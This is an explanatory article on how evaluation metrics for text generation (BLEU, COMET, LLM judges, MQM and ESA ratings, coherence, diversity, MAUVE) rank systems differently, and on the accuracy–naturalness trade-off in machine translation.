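# Why evaluation metrics rank text generators differently, and what a single score hides

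## Metrics, metric families and rankings

Natural language generation is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that write text, such as translations, summaries, answers and dialogue. Researchers compare these programs by running them on the same inputs and scoring the results with evaluation metrics, procedures that turn a text into a number. A metric may count the words an output shares with a human translation, use a neural network to estimate quality, or collect ratings from readers. Sorting the programs by score gives a ranking, and two reasonable metrics can rank the same programs differently. A ranking can determine who wins a competition or which program a company deploys.

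Such a ranking orders systems. A system is a model together with its decoding strategy, the rule that turns the model's next-word probabilities into text. One model with two decoding strategies therefore counts as two systems.

Suppose three translation systems get the following scores out of 100 for accuracy (how well the translation keeps the meaning of the source) and fluency (how well it reads).

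| System | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 90 | 80 |

System A has the highest accuracy, System C has the highest fluency, and all three systems tie on the average. Someone who sees only the averages in the last column would miss a difference that matters a good deal for a drug leaflet, since C's translations stray much further from the source than A's. For a hotel brochure, C might well be the better choice. The tie also depends on weighting accuracy and fluency equally. If accuracy counts for 60% and fluency for 40%, A leads with 82, ahead of B with 80 and C with 78. Swapping the weights reverses the order.

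### From an output to a rank

A typical evaluation starts with a test set of several hundred source passages, called segments, each usually a sentence or a paragraph. Every system produces an output for every segment, and the metric gives each output a segment score. The evaluators then combine each system's segment scores into one system score, usually a plain average, and rank the systems by it. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) used the average for all the human rating methods it compared. Some automatic metrics work differently. BLEU, described below, adds up its word counts over the whole test set before it computes a score.

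Averaging and ranking both discard information. A system that scores 80 on each of ten segments has the same average as one that scores 100 on eight and 0 on two. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, gives the example of a medical model whose output is good 99.9% of the time and harmful the other 0.1%, which is unacceptable however high the average. Ranking then discards the size of the gaps between systems, so scores of 80.1, 80.0 and 60.0 become first, second and third. Many organisers therefore report clusters alongside the ranking, grouping systems whose scores do not differ significantly in a statistical test.

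### Metrics that compare an output with a reference

The oldest automatic metrics in wide use count the words that an output shares with a reference, which is a model answer usually written by a person. BLEU (2002) computes the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It combines the four shares by a geometric mean and lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE, a family of metrics from 2004 that became the standard in summarisation, puts more weight on how much of the reference appears in the output. The metric chrF compares sequences of characters, so "translate" and "translated" count as a partial match.

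The reference sentence "The doctor told him to stop smoking at once" is enough to show the weakness. One system writes "The physician told him he must give up cigarettes immediately", which is a good paraphrase. Another writes "The doctor told him to start smoking at once."

| Word sequences found in the reference | Good paraphrase | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 3 of 10 | 8 of 9 |
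| Two words | 1 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
| Three words | 0 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| Four words | 0 of 7 | 2 of 6 |

A simple overlap score doubles the number of matching single words and divides by the total number of words in the two sentences. The paraphrase gets 2 × 3 / (10 + 9) = 0.32, and the dangerous sentence gets 2 × 8 / (9 + 9) = 0.89. Basic BLEU penalizes the paraphrase more, because a single zero among the four shares makes their geometric mean zero. The paraphrase scores 0 and the dangerous sentence about 0.60. The effect is milder over a whole test set, since nearly every system matches some long sequences, but the bias against rewording remains. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) review two decades of complaints about this bias and find overlap metrics most useful for outputs that are short or have to stay close to the reference wording.

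One solution is to compare words by meaning instead of spelling. BERTScore represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the word and its context, and then measures how close the output's embeddings are to those of the reference. The embeddings of "physician" and "doctor" are close, so the paraphrase regains much of the score it lost. The smoking advice could still be a problem. Oliva and colleagues point out that embedding metrics may treat sentences with opposite meanings as similar, for instance when they differ only by a "not".

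Learned reference-based metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks that developers train to predict the score a human rater would give. They usually take the source, the output and the reference as input. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) describes them as more robust than word overlap for judging modern translation systems. Their scores reflect what the raters in their training data rewarded, which is usually some blend of accuracy and fluency. A reader therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a two-point drop means more mistranslations or clumsier prose.

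The reference limits all these metrics. Reiter argues that it makes no sense to score a generated text by its closeness to a human text if we expect the generated text to be better. The reference may also not have been written by a person. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual contest, announced that references would be optional in its 2026 metrics competition, and that any it supplied would be machine translations that people had corrected or that an automatic process had selected and checked (WMT, 2026).

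### Metrics that need no reference

Quality estimation uses a learned metric to predict how good a translation is from the source and the output, without a reference. It therefore works on text that nobody has translated before, so a system can use it while translating, by generating many candidates and submitting the one with the highest estimate. The system's score then includes credit for the metric's errors as well as for the quality of its translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) presented an automatic ranking of the contest's systems ahead of the human one, and warned of a possible bias towards systems that choose among candidates in this way.

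An LLM judge is a large language model that is given a prompt with one or more outputs, sometimes with a reference, and returns a score or a preference. Its appeal is flexibility, because the prompt can name the quality to evaluate, such as helpfulness, faithfulness to a source or tone, and nobody has to train a new metric. But the score also depends on how the prompt is worded. Oliva and colleagues collect evidence of other biases, including higher scores for longer answers and for text of a kind familiar to the judging model. A polished, verbose answer with a factual error can score higher than a short correct one.

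Likelihood metrics take in the output alone and compute how probable a language model finds it. The usual forms are the average log-probability per word and perplexity, where lower values mean that the text surprised the model less. They reward ordinary, predictable phrasing, and for that reason researchers use them as a rough measure of naturalness. Since they ignore the source, "The doctor told him to start smoking at once" loses nothing for getting the advice backwards. (It may lose a little for being an odd thing for a doctor to say.)

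Distinct-n, a diversity metric common in dialogue research, is the share of different n-word sequences among all those in a system's output. A chatbot that answers every question with "I don't know" gets a low score. But the metric doesn't measure whether the output makes sense, so a program that printed random words would score very well.

The last family of automatic metrics compares distributions. MAUVE, the best known, estimates how much a large sample of a system's texts overlaps with a large sample of human texts. A system scores well if its output as a whole resembles human writing, in its range as well as in its typical sentences. Because MAUVE compares whole collections, it gives no scores for individual segments. Flamich and colleagues, who define naturalness similarly, describe the extreme case of a "translator" that ignores its input and returns random passages of ordinary text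 in the target language, which would be perfectly natural by such a measure but useless for translation.

### Human rating

Evaluators usually treat human judgement as the standard for testing other metrics, but it is also a family of metrics with its own scoring rules. The simplest protocol in translation is Direct Assessment, in which a rater reads an output and scores it from 0 to 100. It is quick, and any competent bilingual can do it, but according to Kocmi and colleagues, the scores vary a lot between raters and are biased towards fluency.

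Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the overall impression with a list of faults. Trained experts mark every error in the text, assign it to a category such as terminology or style, and grade it as major or minor. The usual formula then gives

segment score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors).

Two major errors give an MQM score of −10. The formula ignores length, so if the same passage appears twice with the same mistakes, the score falls to −20 although the quality has not changed. Kocmi and colleagues estimated that MQM costs up to about ten times as much per segment as Direct Assessment, and offered Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a compromise. In ESA, raters mark major and minor errors without categorizing them, then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. On English–German translations by 12 systems and one human, ESA ranked 74 of the 78 pairs of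 competitors (94.9%) the same way as an independent set of high-quality MQM ratings. A new round of MQM did no better. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and ESA as the de facto gold standards of the WMT contests.

However, raters miss errors, and those who hurry miss more. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 professional linguists re-rated English–Russian translations from the 2024 contest without time pressure. The contest's own raters had spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked 0.65 errors per segment. The linguists spent over six minutes and marked 4.66. They also used a more detailed protocol called RATE, so this comparison alone can't show whether the difference came from the raters or the protocol. But in-house raters who followed nearly the same ESA procedure as the contest, and took about two and a half minutes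 per segment, marked 3.34 errors, so most of the difference seems to come from who rates and how carefully.

Even with the raters and their annotations held fixed, the scoring rule can change the winner. Popov and colleagues computed two system scores from the linguists' work. One averages the accuracy and fluency ratings, and the other applies the MQM weights to the marked errors, written as a penalty so that lower is better. These are the top four competitors:

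| Competitor | Average rating (higher is better) | Error penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 83.94 | 9.38 |
| Dubformer | 83.87 | 8.21 |
| Claude 3.5 | 80.60 | 9.27 |
| Unbabel Tower 70B | 78.56 | 10.99 |

The human translator ranks first by rating and third by error penalty. The lead in the ratings is only 0.07 points, too small to mean much. The third place is more reliable, because all eight competitors differed significantly from one another on the error penalty.

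The number of translations shown on screen at once can also affect the ranking. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed raters one, two, three or four Japanese translations of the same text at a time. Showing three at a time cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and improved agreement between raters. It also moved the human translation from fifth to third among ten competitors, and showing two at a time swapped the top two systems. Some of these rank changes are surely noise, as the top scores were close. WMT (2026) planned to adopt contrastive rating for every system in its 2026 contest.

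### From two scores to one

Machine translation existed before the practice of giving a translation a single score. The ALPAC committee, which assessed the field for the US government in 1966, rated "intelligibility" and "fidelity" separately. In the early 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA kept both scales in its evaluations but called them "fluency" and "adequacy". The first WMT contests, in 2006 and 2007, used fluency and adequacy as their official scores.

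Evaluators then merged adequacy and fluency into a single judgment, mostly for practical reasons. From 2008, WMT raters ranked outputs against each other, which Kocmi and colleagues say took less effort and produced better agreement than the separate scales had. A 2016 review recommended that evaluators concentrate on adequacy and use fluency only to break ties, and in 2017 Direct Assessment replaced ranking. Flamich and colleagues add two deeper causes. The two concepts lacked widely accepted formal definitions, which made it hard to write guidelines for raters. Systems tuned for accuracy alone also produced fluent text anyway, so the distinction began to seem unnecessary. Automatic evaluation had also moved toward single scores. By 2010, Reiter writes, the field expected BLEU in translation papers and ROUGE in summarisation papers.

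RATE returns to the older practice of rating accuracy and fluency on separate scales. From their English–Russian data, Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have overtaken human translators in accuracy while still trailing them in fluency. A single score can easily hide this pattern because the two differences offset each other.

### What researchers use

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied current evaluation practice in a meta-analysis, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. They gathered 14,171 papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, had three language models extract each paper's evaluation methods, and merged the answers. Their main analysis covers 3,334 papers on the 30 most common tasks with open-ended text as output, which excludes code generation and mathematics. They also had people read 110 of the papers to check the extraction. The two agreed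 95% of the time on whether a paper used an LLM judge and 90% on whether it used human raters. Agreement on automatic metrics was lower, at about 75%, mainly because the models included some papers that the readers would not have called text generation.

About 95% of the 3,334 papers used automatic metrics. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years. The older overlap metrics are still widely used. Among the roughly 8,000 generation papers in the wider collection, 2,384 used BLEU and 1,838 used ROUGE, compared with 886 for BERTScore and 745 for perplexity. In translation, BLEU fell from 88.6% of papers in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, but COMET had reached only 39.0% by then. Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia". It happens partly because older datasets come with a single reference, and overlap with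 it is quick to compute. Comparability with earlier papers is a good reason to keep reporting BLEU, but not to treat it as the main evidence.

It is less clear whether human evaluation is disappearing. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers for keywords and found human evaluation in 34% to 42% of them every year since 2018, with no significant trend over the last decade. Their percentages are not directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, because their collection covers more venues and keyword search misses papers with unusual wording. The decline that Yang and colleagues report is modest, and in their data papers with an LLM judge were more likely than others to include human raters. Among papers that use an LLM judge, 38.6% report no human evaluation in the keyword survey, close to the 36% calculated from the counts in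 the meta-analysis. Of the 433 papers in the meta-analysis that used both an LLM judge and human raters, only 254 compared the judge's scores with the human ones.

Authors often report a metric without stating which quality it measures. For Yang and colleagues, two annotators read a random 50 of the papers and looked for such a statement for each of 183 metrics. Both found one for 21% of the metrics, and only 6% of the papers included one for every metric they used. Most of the metrics with a statement were built for a single purpose, as Distinct was for diversity. Authors stated what BLEU measured in 12% of its appearances and never did so for BERTScore. Some said BLEU measured coherence, while others said it measured relevance or the retention of content.

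## Why likelihood and diversity measures favour different texts

In open-ended generation, a system continues a text such as a story or a news report, and many different continuations would be acceptable. Researchers often report a metric called coherence, which is the average log-probability of the text under a language model. Coherence measures how predictable the text is, so text that keeps repeating itself scores among the highest. Diversity metrics penalize repetition, so the two kinds of metric tend to rank the same systems in opposite orders, and readers may agree with neither ranking.

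### The formulas

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability. For a continuation of n tokens, Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, use the definition

coherence = (1/n) × [log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + … + log p(token n | prompt, all earlier tokens)].

The probabilities come from an outside model, usually OPT-2.7B, and not from the system that wrote the text. The highest possible value is 0, which would require every token to be certain. Perplexity puts the same quantity on another scale:

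perplexity = exp(−average log-probability).

A coherence of −2.74 corresponds to a perplexity of exp(2.74) = 15.5, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 15 or 16 equally likely tokens. With the same outside model and the same prompt, both metrics always rank two texts in the same order. But papers compute them with different models and often leave the prompt out of the perplexity, so values from different papers are rarely comparable.

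The usual diversity metric multiplies three ratios, for sequences of two, three and four tokens:

diversity = (unique pairs / all pairs) × (unique triples / all triples) × (unique quadruples / all quadruples).

"The cat sat the cat sat" has three distinct pairs out of five, three distinct triples out of four, and three distinct quadruples out of three. Its diversity is 3/5 × 3/4 × 3/3 = 0.45. The formula measures repetition only within a single text, so a system that answered every prompt with the same well-written paragraph would still get a high score.

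MAUVE would catch that system, because it compares whole collections of texts. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, start from two kinds of error: a system can write texts that people would hardly ever write, and it can fail to write texts that people do write. To measure both, they turn every text into an embedding, sort the embeddings into clusters, and record the share of human texts (P) and of machine texts (Q) in each cluster. They then mix the two distributions in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q with λ between 0 and 1, and compute how far P and Q each lie from the mixture. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero for identical distributions. Each λ gives one point,

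(exp(−KL(P‖R)), exp(−KL(Q‖R))),

and MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. Two identical collections score 1, which papers often print as 100.

### How repetition becomes likely

Once a phrase has appeared in a text, the model gives a second copy a higher probability than it gave the first. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that the probability of a repeated sentence rises almost steadily with each further copy, and that after ten copies the sentence was much more likely in every model tested.

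A decoding strategy that looks for probable text can hardly avoid repetition. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so it copies earlier text once copying becomes the most likely option, and each copy makes the next more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that this effect is stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the ones greedy decoding picks. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82% of these openings led to a loop.

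Suppose a system writes "the cat sat" ten times, and the outside model gives each token a probability of 0.1 in the first copy, 0.5 in the second and 0.95 in the other eight. The average log-probability is (ln 0.1 + ln 0.5 + 8 × ln 0.95) / 10 = −0.34, which gives an excellent perplexity of 1.4. The diversity is only 3/29 × 3/28 × 3/27, or about 0.001. If the system instead draws 30 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the model gives each a probability of 1 in 50,000, the average log-probability is −10.8 and the perplexity is 50,000. But the tokens almost certainly contain no repeated pair, so the diversity is 1, the maximum.

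Optimizing either metric alone therefore tends to produce poor text. In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, a study of over 1.8 million continuations, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024) expect optimizing for coherence to produce repetitive text, and optimizing for diversity to produce text that barely relates to the prompt.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the simplest way to move a system between these extremes. Before drawing the next token, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two candidate tokens, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the procedure turns into greedy decoding.

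*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) shows samples from a single model trained on news, generated at different temperatures. At temperature 0, the model produced the same sentence every time, beginning "The company's shares rose 1.5 percent to 1.81 percent". At 0.7, the sentences were varied and mostly sensible. At 1.0, they were still grammatical but often made little sense as a whole. At 2.0, they were also ungrammatical, as in "Front wants zero house blood number places than above spin 5".

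For scores over the same range, Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Decoded*, ran seven models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on prompts from news, Wikipedia and fiction. These are the averages over all seven, with diversity and MAUVE out of 100:

| Temperature | Coherence | Diversity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.76 | 10.6 | 25.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.92 | 17.2 | 37.3 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | 34.9 | 60.7 |
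| 0.7 | −1.70 | 66.1 | 82.9 |
| 0.9 | −2.48 | 88.4 | 90.9 |
| 1.0 | −3.07 | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| Human text | −2.74 | 93.3 | 100 |

Coherence and diversity rank the six temperatures in exactly opposite orders. If higher coherence meant better text, the human writers would rank sixth of seven. People choose improbable words fairly often, so a text that never does is more predictable than human writing, but not necessarily better. These figures may not carry over to chatbots, since the experiments left out models fine-tuned on example answers.

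### Beam search, nucleus sampling and contrastive search

Beam search keeps the w most probable partial texts at each step and extends all of them, so it finds more likely texts than greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws the next token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This excludes the many unlikely tokens that ruin text at high temperatures.

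Contrastive search penalizes repetition directly. From the k most probable tokens, it takes the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) × probability − α × similarity,

where similarity compares the model's internal representation of the candidate with those of all earlier tokens and keeps the closest match. Say α is 0.6 and the text has already used "sat". The candidate "sat", with probability 0.7 and similarity 0.9, gets 0.28 − 0.54 = −0.26. The candidate "slept", with 0.2 and 0.4, gets 0.08 − 0.24 = −0.16 and wins, although it is much less probable.

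*Decoding Decoded* has scores for these strategies too, averaged in the same way:

| Decoding strategy | Coherence | Diversity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, w = 3 | −0.72 | 12.8 | 25.3 |
| Beam search, w = 50 | −0.55 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | −2.21 | 87.6 | 90.1 |
| Contrastive search, α = 0.6, k = 5 | −1.62 | 69.9 | 73.8 |
| Contrastive search, α = 1.0, k = 50 | −5.76 | 88.0 | 11.3 |

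Searching for probable text with a wider beam produces more repetition. Given the opening of a news report about two French journalists kidnapped near Kabul, beam search copied the opening sentence word for word, twice. The last row shows the opposite failure. With α at 1.0, probability drops out of the formula, and the program takes whichever of 50 candidates is least like the text so far. The result scores as high on diversity as nucleus sampling, but MAUVE falls from 90 to 11.

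### The temperature sweep

Caccia and colleagues used temperature to settle a dispute about training methods. Around 2017, several groups began training text generators as generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce text that a second network can't distinguish from real text. Most reported scores for quality but not for diversity.

One popular test replaced real language with a fixed, randomly initialized network, so that researchers could compute the exact probability of any output. The score was the negative log-likelihood of a generator's output under this network, with lower values better. Four GANs had reported scores between 6.91 and 8.74. An ordinary model, trained only to predict the next token, scored 9.40 at temperature 1.0 and looked worse than all four. The same model scored 5.50 at temperature 0.4. Close to 0, it produced a single sequence repeatedly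 and scored 4.58, the best result.

Caccia and colleagues proposed running every system at many temperatures and plotting quality against diversity, which gives each system a curve instead of a point. If one system's curve lies above another's throughout, that system is better at every level of diversity. If the curves cross, the better system depends on how much diversity the user wants. On the synthetic task and on real news text, the ordinary model beat the GANs along the whole curve. They concluded that GAN training had mostly made the output less varied, which could look like progress if only quality were measured.

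The sweep's reliability depends on the metrics on its axes. When Caccia and colleagues matched a model's BLEU score to that of the training data, many of the model's sentences were nearly meaningless. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) applied the sweep to a new GAN and found mixed results. The GAN did slightly better on a distance between embeddings, but the ordinary model was more diverse according to scores based on language models.

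### Contrastive search against contrastive decoding

Su and Xu compared contrastive search with a rival that has a confusingly similar name. Contrastive decoding runs a large and a small model side by side and picks the token whose log-probability under the large model exceeds that under the small one by the most, among tokens the large model finds reasonably likely. Both methods generated up to 256 tokens with GPT-2 XL. On news, the scores were as follows, with three older strategies for comparison:

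| Decoding strategy | Coherence | Diversity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | −2.61 | 93.5 | 89.5 |
| Typical sampling | −3.26 | 95.4 | 91.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | −2.16 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Contrastive search | −1.39 | 93.7 | 84.1 |

A different method scores best on each metric, and contrastive search scores best on none, yet people preferred it to contrastive decoding. Four native speakers compared texts from the two methods on 150 prompts and judged which was more likely to be written by a human. They chose contrastive search in 68.5% of the news comparisons, against 29.5% for contrastive decoding, with similar margins for Wikipedia (65% to 33%) and stories (67% to 32%). Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE does not reflect human preferences, and that a good balance of coherence and diversity matches them better. On news, contrastive search beats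 nucleus sampling on both coherence and diversity, so the trade-off between them, though a strong tendency, has exceptions.

The comparison warrants caution because Su had co-invented both contrastive search and this version of the coherence metric. It also computed MAUVE on only the first 128 tokens of each text, so any repetition that began later did not affect the score. One Wikipedia continuation by contrastive decoding repeats the word "company" many times in a row.

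Later evidence is more favourable to MAUVE. In *Decoding Decoded*, five native speakers ranked 39 continuations for each of three prompts. Their scores had a moderate positive correlation with MAUVE, a weaker one with coherence and no significant correlation with diversity. This is compatible with Su and Xu's result, because the 39 continuations included some terrible ones, which are easy to separate from the rest, whereas Su and Xu compared two fairly good methods.

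### What readers reward

In *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garcés Arias (2026) tested both metrics against ratings of individual texts. The texts and ratings come from earlier work. Each of 50 prompts from news and Wikipedia has one human continuation and five by the model Qwen2.5-7B under different decoding strategies. Two people rated every text for overall quality on a five-point scale. The correlations below use the 250 machine texts and the average of the two ratings.

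The main scores are based on how a metric changes over the course of a text. For example, the analysis recalculates diversity after every token to produce a curve, then uses dynamic time warping to stretch that curve to fit a human one as closely as possible. The score is higher when the curve fits the 50 human curves more closely on average. The score's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.536 for diversity (95% interval 0.442 to 0.615) but only 0.146 for coherence (0.012 to 0.285).

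The diversity curves may add nothing to the plain diversity of the finished text, which had a correlation of 0.511. The interval for the difference, −0.082 to 0.141, includes zero. Q*Text, a composite that includes both metrics, had a higher correlation of 0.612, but its lead over the diversity curves could also be due to chance. The plain coherence of the finished text correlated slightly negatively with both raters' scores (−0.226 and −0.053), so more predictable texts got, if anything, lower ratings.

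The two raters did not agree very well, with a weighted kappa of 0.324, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. The diversity of the finished text correlated at 0.560 with one rater's scores and at 0.276 with the other's, so the strength of the result depends a good deal on the rater. Garcés Arias also points out that the study used a single generator and only English texts, and that the records of how the stored coherence and diversity values were produced are incomplete. Recomputing the curves on the first 64 tokens gave correlations of 0.330 for diversity and 0.037 for coherence, and on the first 128 tokens 0.440 and 0.177. The gap between diversity and coherence is therefore probably real, though the ratings still referred to whole texts.

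Diversity predicts ratings here but did not in *Decoding Decoded*, most likely because the pools of systems differ. The earlier pool included contrastive search with extreme settings, which produces varied nonsense, so high diversity could mean very good or very bad text. The 2026 pool has no such system. Its worst-rated strategy is beam search, with an average rating of 2.00, and beam search is prone to repetition, which a diversity metric detects easily. The difference in pools can't fully explain the result, because the diversity correlations remained after adjusting for decoding strategy, but it does mean that neither study's correlation is a fixed property of the metric.

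Nucleus sampling had the highest average rating of the machine strategies, 2.69, compared with 3.26 for the human texts. Contrastive search, the winner in 2022, got 2.30, below all three sampling methods. It had been among the raters' favourites for news in *Decoding Decoded*, with the same settings but a different model, Mistral 7B. MAUVE ranked nucleus sampling last of the five and beam search second, but 50 texts per strategy are too few for that order to mean much.

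### Does "coherence" deserve its name?

In ordinary use, a text is coherent if its parts fit together. *Adaptive Contrastive Search* (2024) gave human raters a similar definition, asking whether a text stays on topic, but also reported average log-probability as "coherence". The two overlap a little, since words unrelated to the prompt are usually improbable. But average log-probability also penalizes good choices. In *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, Nguyen (2021) gives the example of a story in which a girl takes the yacht to school, where "bus" would be far more probable but duller. Nguyen also describes a chatbot that says a shop is open at weekends and then that it will be closed on Saturday. Every word is ordinary, so the contradiction does little to raise perplexity.

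Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*. They damaged 500 human passages in nine ways, and also had a language model paraphrase them without changing the meaning. A coherence metric's score should change more under the damage than under the paraphrase. The table shows how much each score changed under the most severe version of each change, in units of how much the score varies between samples of human text. CHORD is the paper's own metric.

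| Change to the text | Perplexity (GPT-2) | MAUVE (GPT-2) | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 27.3 | 6.0 |
| Contradiction | 1.1 | 27.6 | 84.3 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 | 23.1 | 25.6 |
| Words shuffled | 46.9 | 1.1 | 740 |
| Sentences repeated | 62.4 | 56.5 | 857 |

Perplexity reacted no more to a contradiction than to a harmless rewording. It did react strongly to shuffled words and to sentences from unrelated documents (35.9), so it detects severe incoherence. The test used perplexity without a prompt, whereas the coherence formula conditions on one, but a prompt would hardly help detect a contradiction between two later sentences. "Predictability" would be a more accurate name for what the coherence formula measures. In practice, *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (2024) warns, when a decoding strategy raises coherence, some of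 the gain may come from repetition.

MAUVE also missed the contradictions, and with GPT-2 embeddings it missed shuffled words too. The embeddings seem to be at fault, not the formula. CHORD takes its embeddings from a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, with a prompt about the coherence and ordering of ideas, and it detected all nine kinds of damage. When Liu and colleagues combined these embeddings with MAUVE's way of comparing distributions, the combination still detected all nine, whereas GPT-2 embeddings with CHORD's distance detected three. Liu and colleagues designed both CHORD and the test, so an independent trial would be useful.

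## The trade-off between accuracy and naturalness in translation

In translation, accuracy and naturalness tend to conflict. Flamich and colleagues argue that once a system is good enough, it can improve on one only by getting worse on the other, so a single score can't describe it fully. They give a mathematical proof and test the claim on systems from the 2024 WMT contest. The proof is short, so most of the room for dispute is in how they define the two goals.

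### Defining accuracy and naturalness

The definition of accuracy starts with a distortion, a function that takes a source text, a reference and a system's translation, and returns a lower number the better the translation preserves the meaning. Averaging over many texts and reversing the sign gives

accuracy = −(average distortion).

Almost every translation metric, including BLEU, COMET and quality estimation, measures accuracy in this sense, because each compares the translation with a reference or the source.

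Naturalness leaves the source out. If a system translated a very large random sample of texts, its outputs would have some distribution Q, which records how often each possible text occurs. With R as the distribution of ordinary text in the target language,

naturalness = −distance(Q, R).

The distance is zero when Q and R are identical and positive otherwise, so the highest possible naturalness is 0. At that value, nobody could tell a collection of the system's translations from one of ordinary texts. The evaluator chooses R, and Flamich and colleagues advise against using human translations because they often contain "translationese", the slightly foreign phrasing that translators carry over from the source. Naturalness in this sense is a property of a system as a whole, and many individual sentences have a translation that is both accurate and fluent.

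The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" is hard to translate both accurately and naturally. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd. Using "female teacher" once does little harm, but a system that translates every "Lehrerin" this way will use the phrase far more often than English writers do.

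An example with invented numbers shows the conflict. Suppose a system translates only sentences about a Lehrerin, and a translation scores 100 for accuracy if it mentions that she is a woman and 80 if it doesn't. English writers use "female teacher" in 2% of such sentences, and the distance is the difference, in percentage points, between that rate and the system's.

| How often the system writes "female teacher" | Accuracy | Naturalness |
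|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0 | −2 |
| 2% | 80.4 | 0 |
| 51% | 90.2 | −49 |
| 100% | 100.0 | −98 |

Going from 0% to 2% improves both scores. Beyond 2%, every gain in accuracy costs some naturalness.

### The best accuracy at each level of naturalness

Flamich and colleagues define A(N) as the highest accuracy any possible system can reach with a naturalness of at least N. In the example, A(0) is 80.4, A(−49) is 90.2 and A(−98) is 100.

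First, A(N) never rises as N rises. Every system with a naturalness of at least −10 also has a naturalness of at least −20, so raising the minimum can only remove systems. The highest accuracy among those that remain can't exceed the highest accuracy in the original set.

Second, A(N) is concave, which means that a straight line between two points on the curve never runs above it. Given the most accurate system at each of two levels of naturalness, we can build a third that tosses a fair coin for each source text to decide which of the two translates it. Accuracy is an average over texts, so the mixture's accuracy is exactly halfway between theirs. Its naturalness is at least halfway, and can be higher because opposite deviations cancel out. For example, a system that writes "female teacher" 0% of the time and one that writes it 4% of the time both have a naturalness of −2, but an equal mixture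 writes it 2% of the time and is perfectly natural. The mixture is one of the possible systems, so the most accurate system at the halfway level must be at least as accurate as the mixture. The same argument with a biased coin covers every other point on the line.

The second proof works only if a mixture is never further from R than its parts are on average, which is true for most of the usual distances, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Concavity also means that a system that is already very accurate may have to give up a lot of naturalness for a little more accuracy, and a very natural system may have to give up a lot of accuracy to become slightly more natural.

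### Does the curve have to fall?

These two properties don't yet establish a trade-off, because a horizontal line has both. There is a trade-off only if the most accurate system possible isn't perfectly natural, meaning that its outputs don't have exactly the distribution R. An evaluator could force a match by defining R as the distribution of that system's outputs, but then the standard for natural English would differ between translations from German and translations from Japanese. Flamich and colleagues consider this absurd and require that R not depend on the source language. An exact match would then be an extraordinary coincidence.

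They also prove a result for evaluators who do use human translations as R. If a source text can have more than one translation, no accuracy metric can guarantee that the most accurate system is also perfectly natural. A metric might succeed for one collection of texts, but some arbitrarily small change to the collection would make it fail.

Measuring naturalness against an independent standard, R, also penalizes differences in topic. German newspapers mention the Bundestag more often than English ones do, so even flawless translations of German news would count as less natural than ordinary English text. An evaluator can choose an R with similar topics, but R then depends on the source texts, which the argument was meant to rule out. Some of the trade-off that the theory guarantees may therefore have little to do with style.

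### The same trade-off in images

The theory comes from image restoration, in which programs sharpen blurred photographs or remove noise. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that there is a trade-off between how close restored images are to the originals and how realistic they look overall. For example, if a pixel was equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), a program that always answers with grey (0.5) has an average squared error of 0.25, the lowest possible, but grey never occurred in the originals. A program that picks black or white at random produces realistic pixels, but its average squared error is 0.5.

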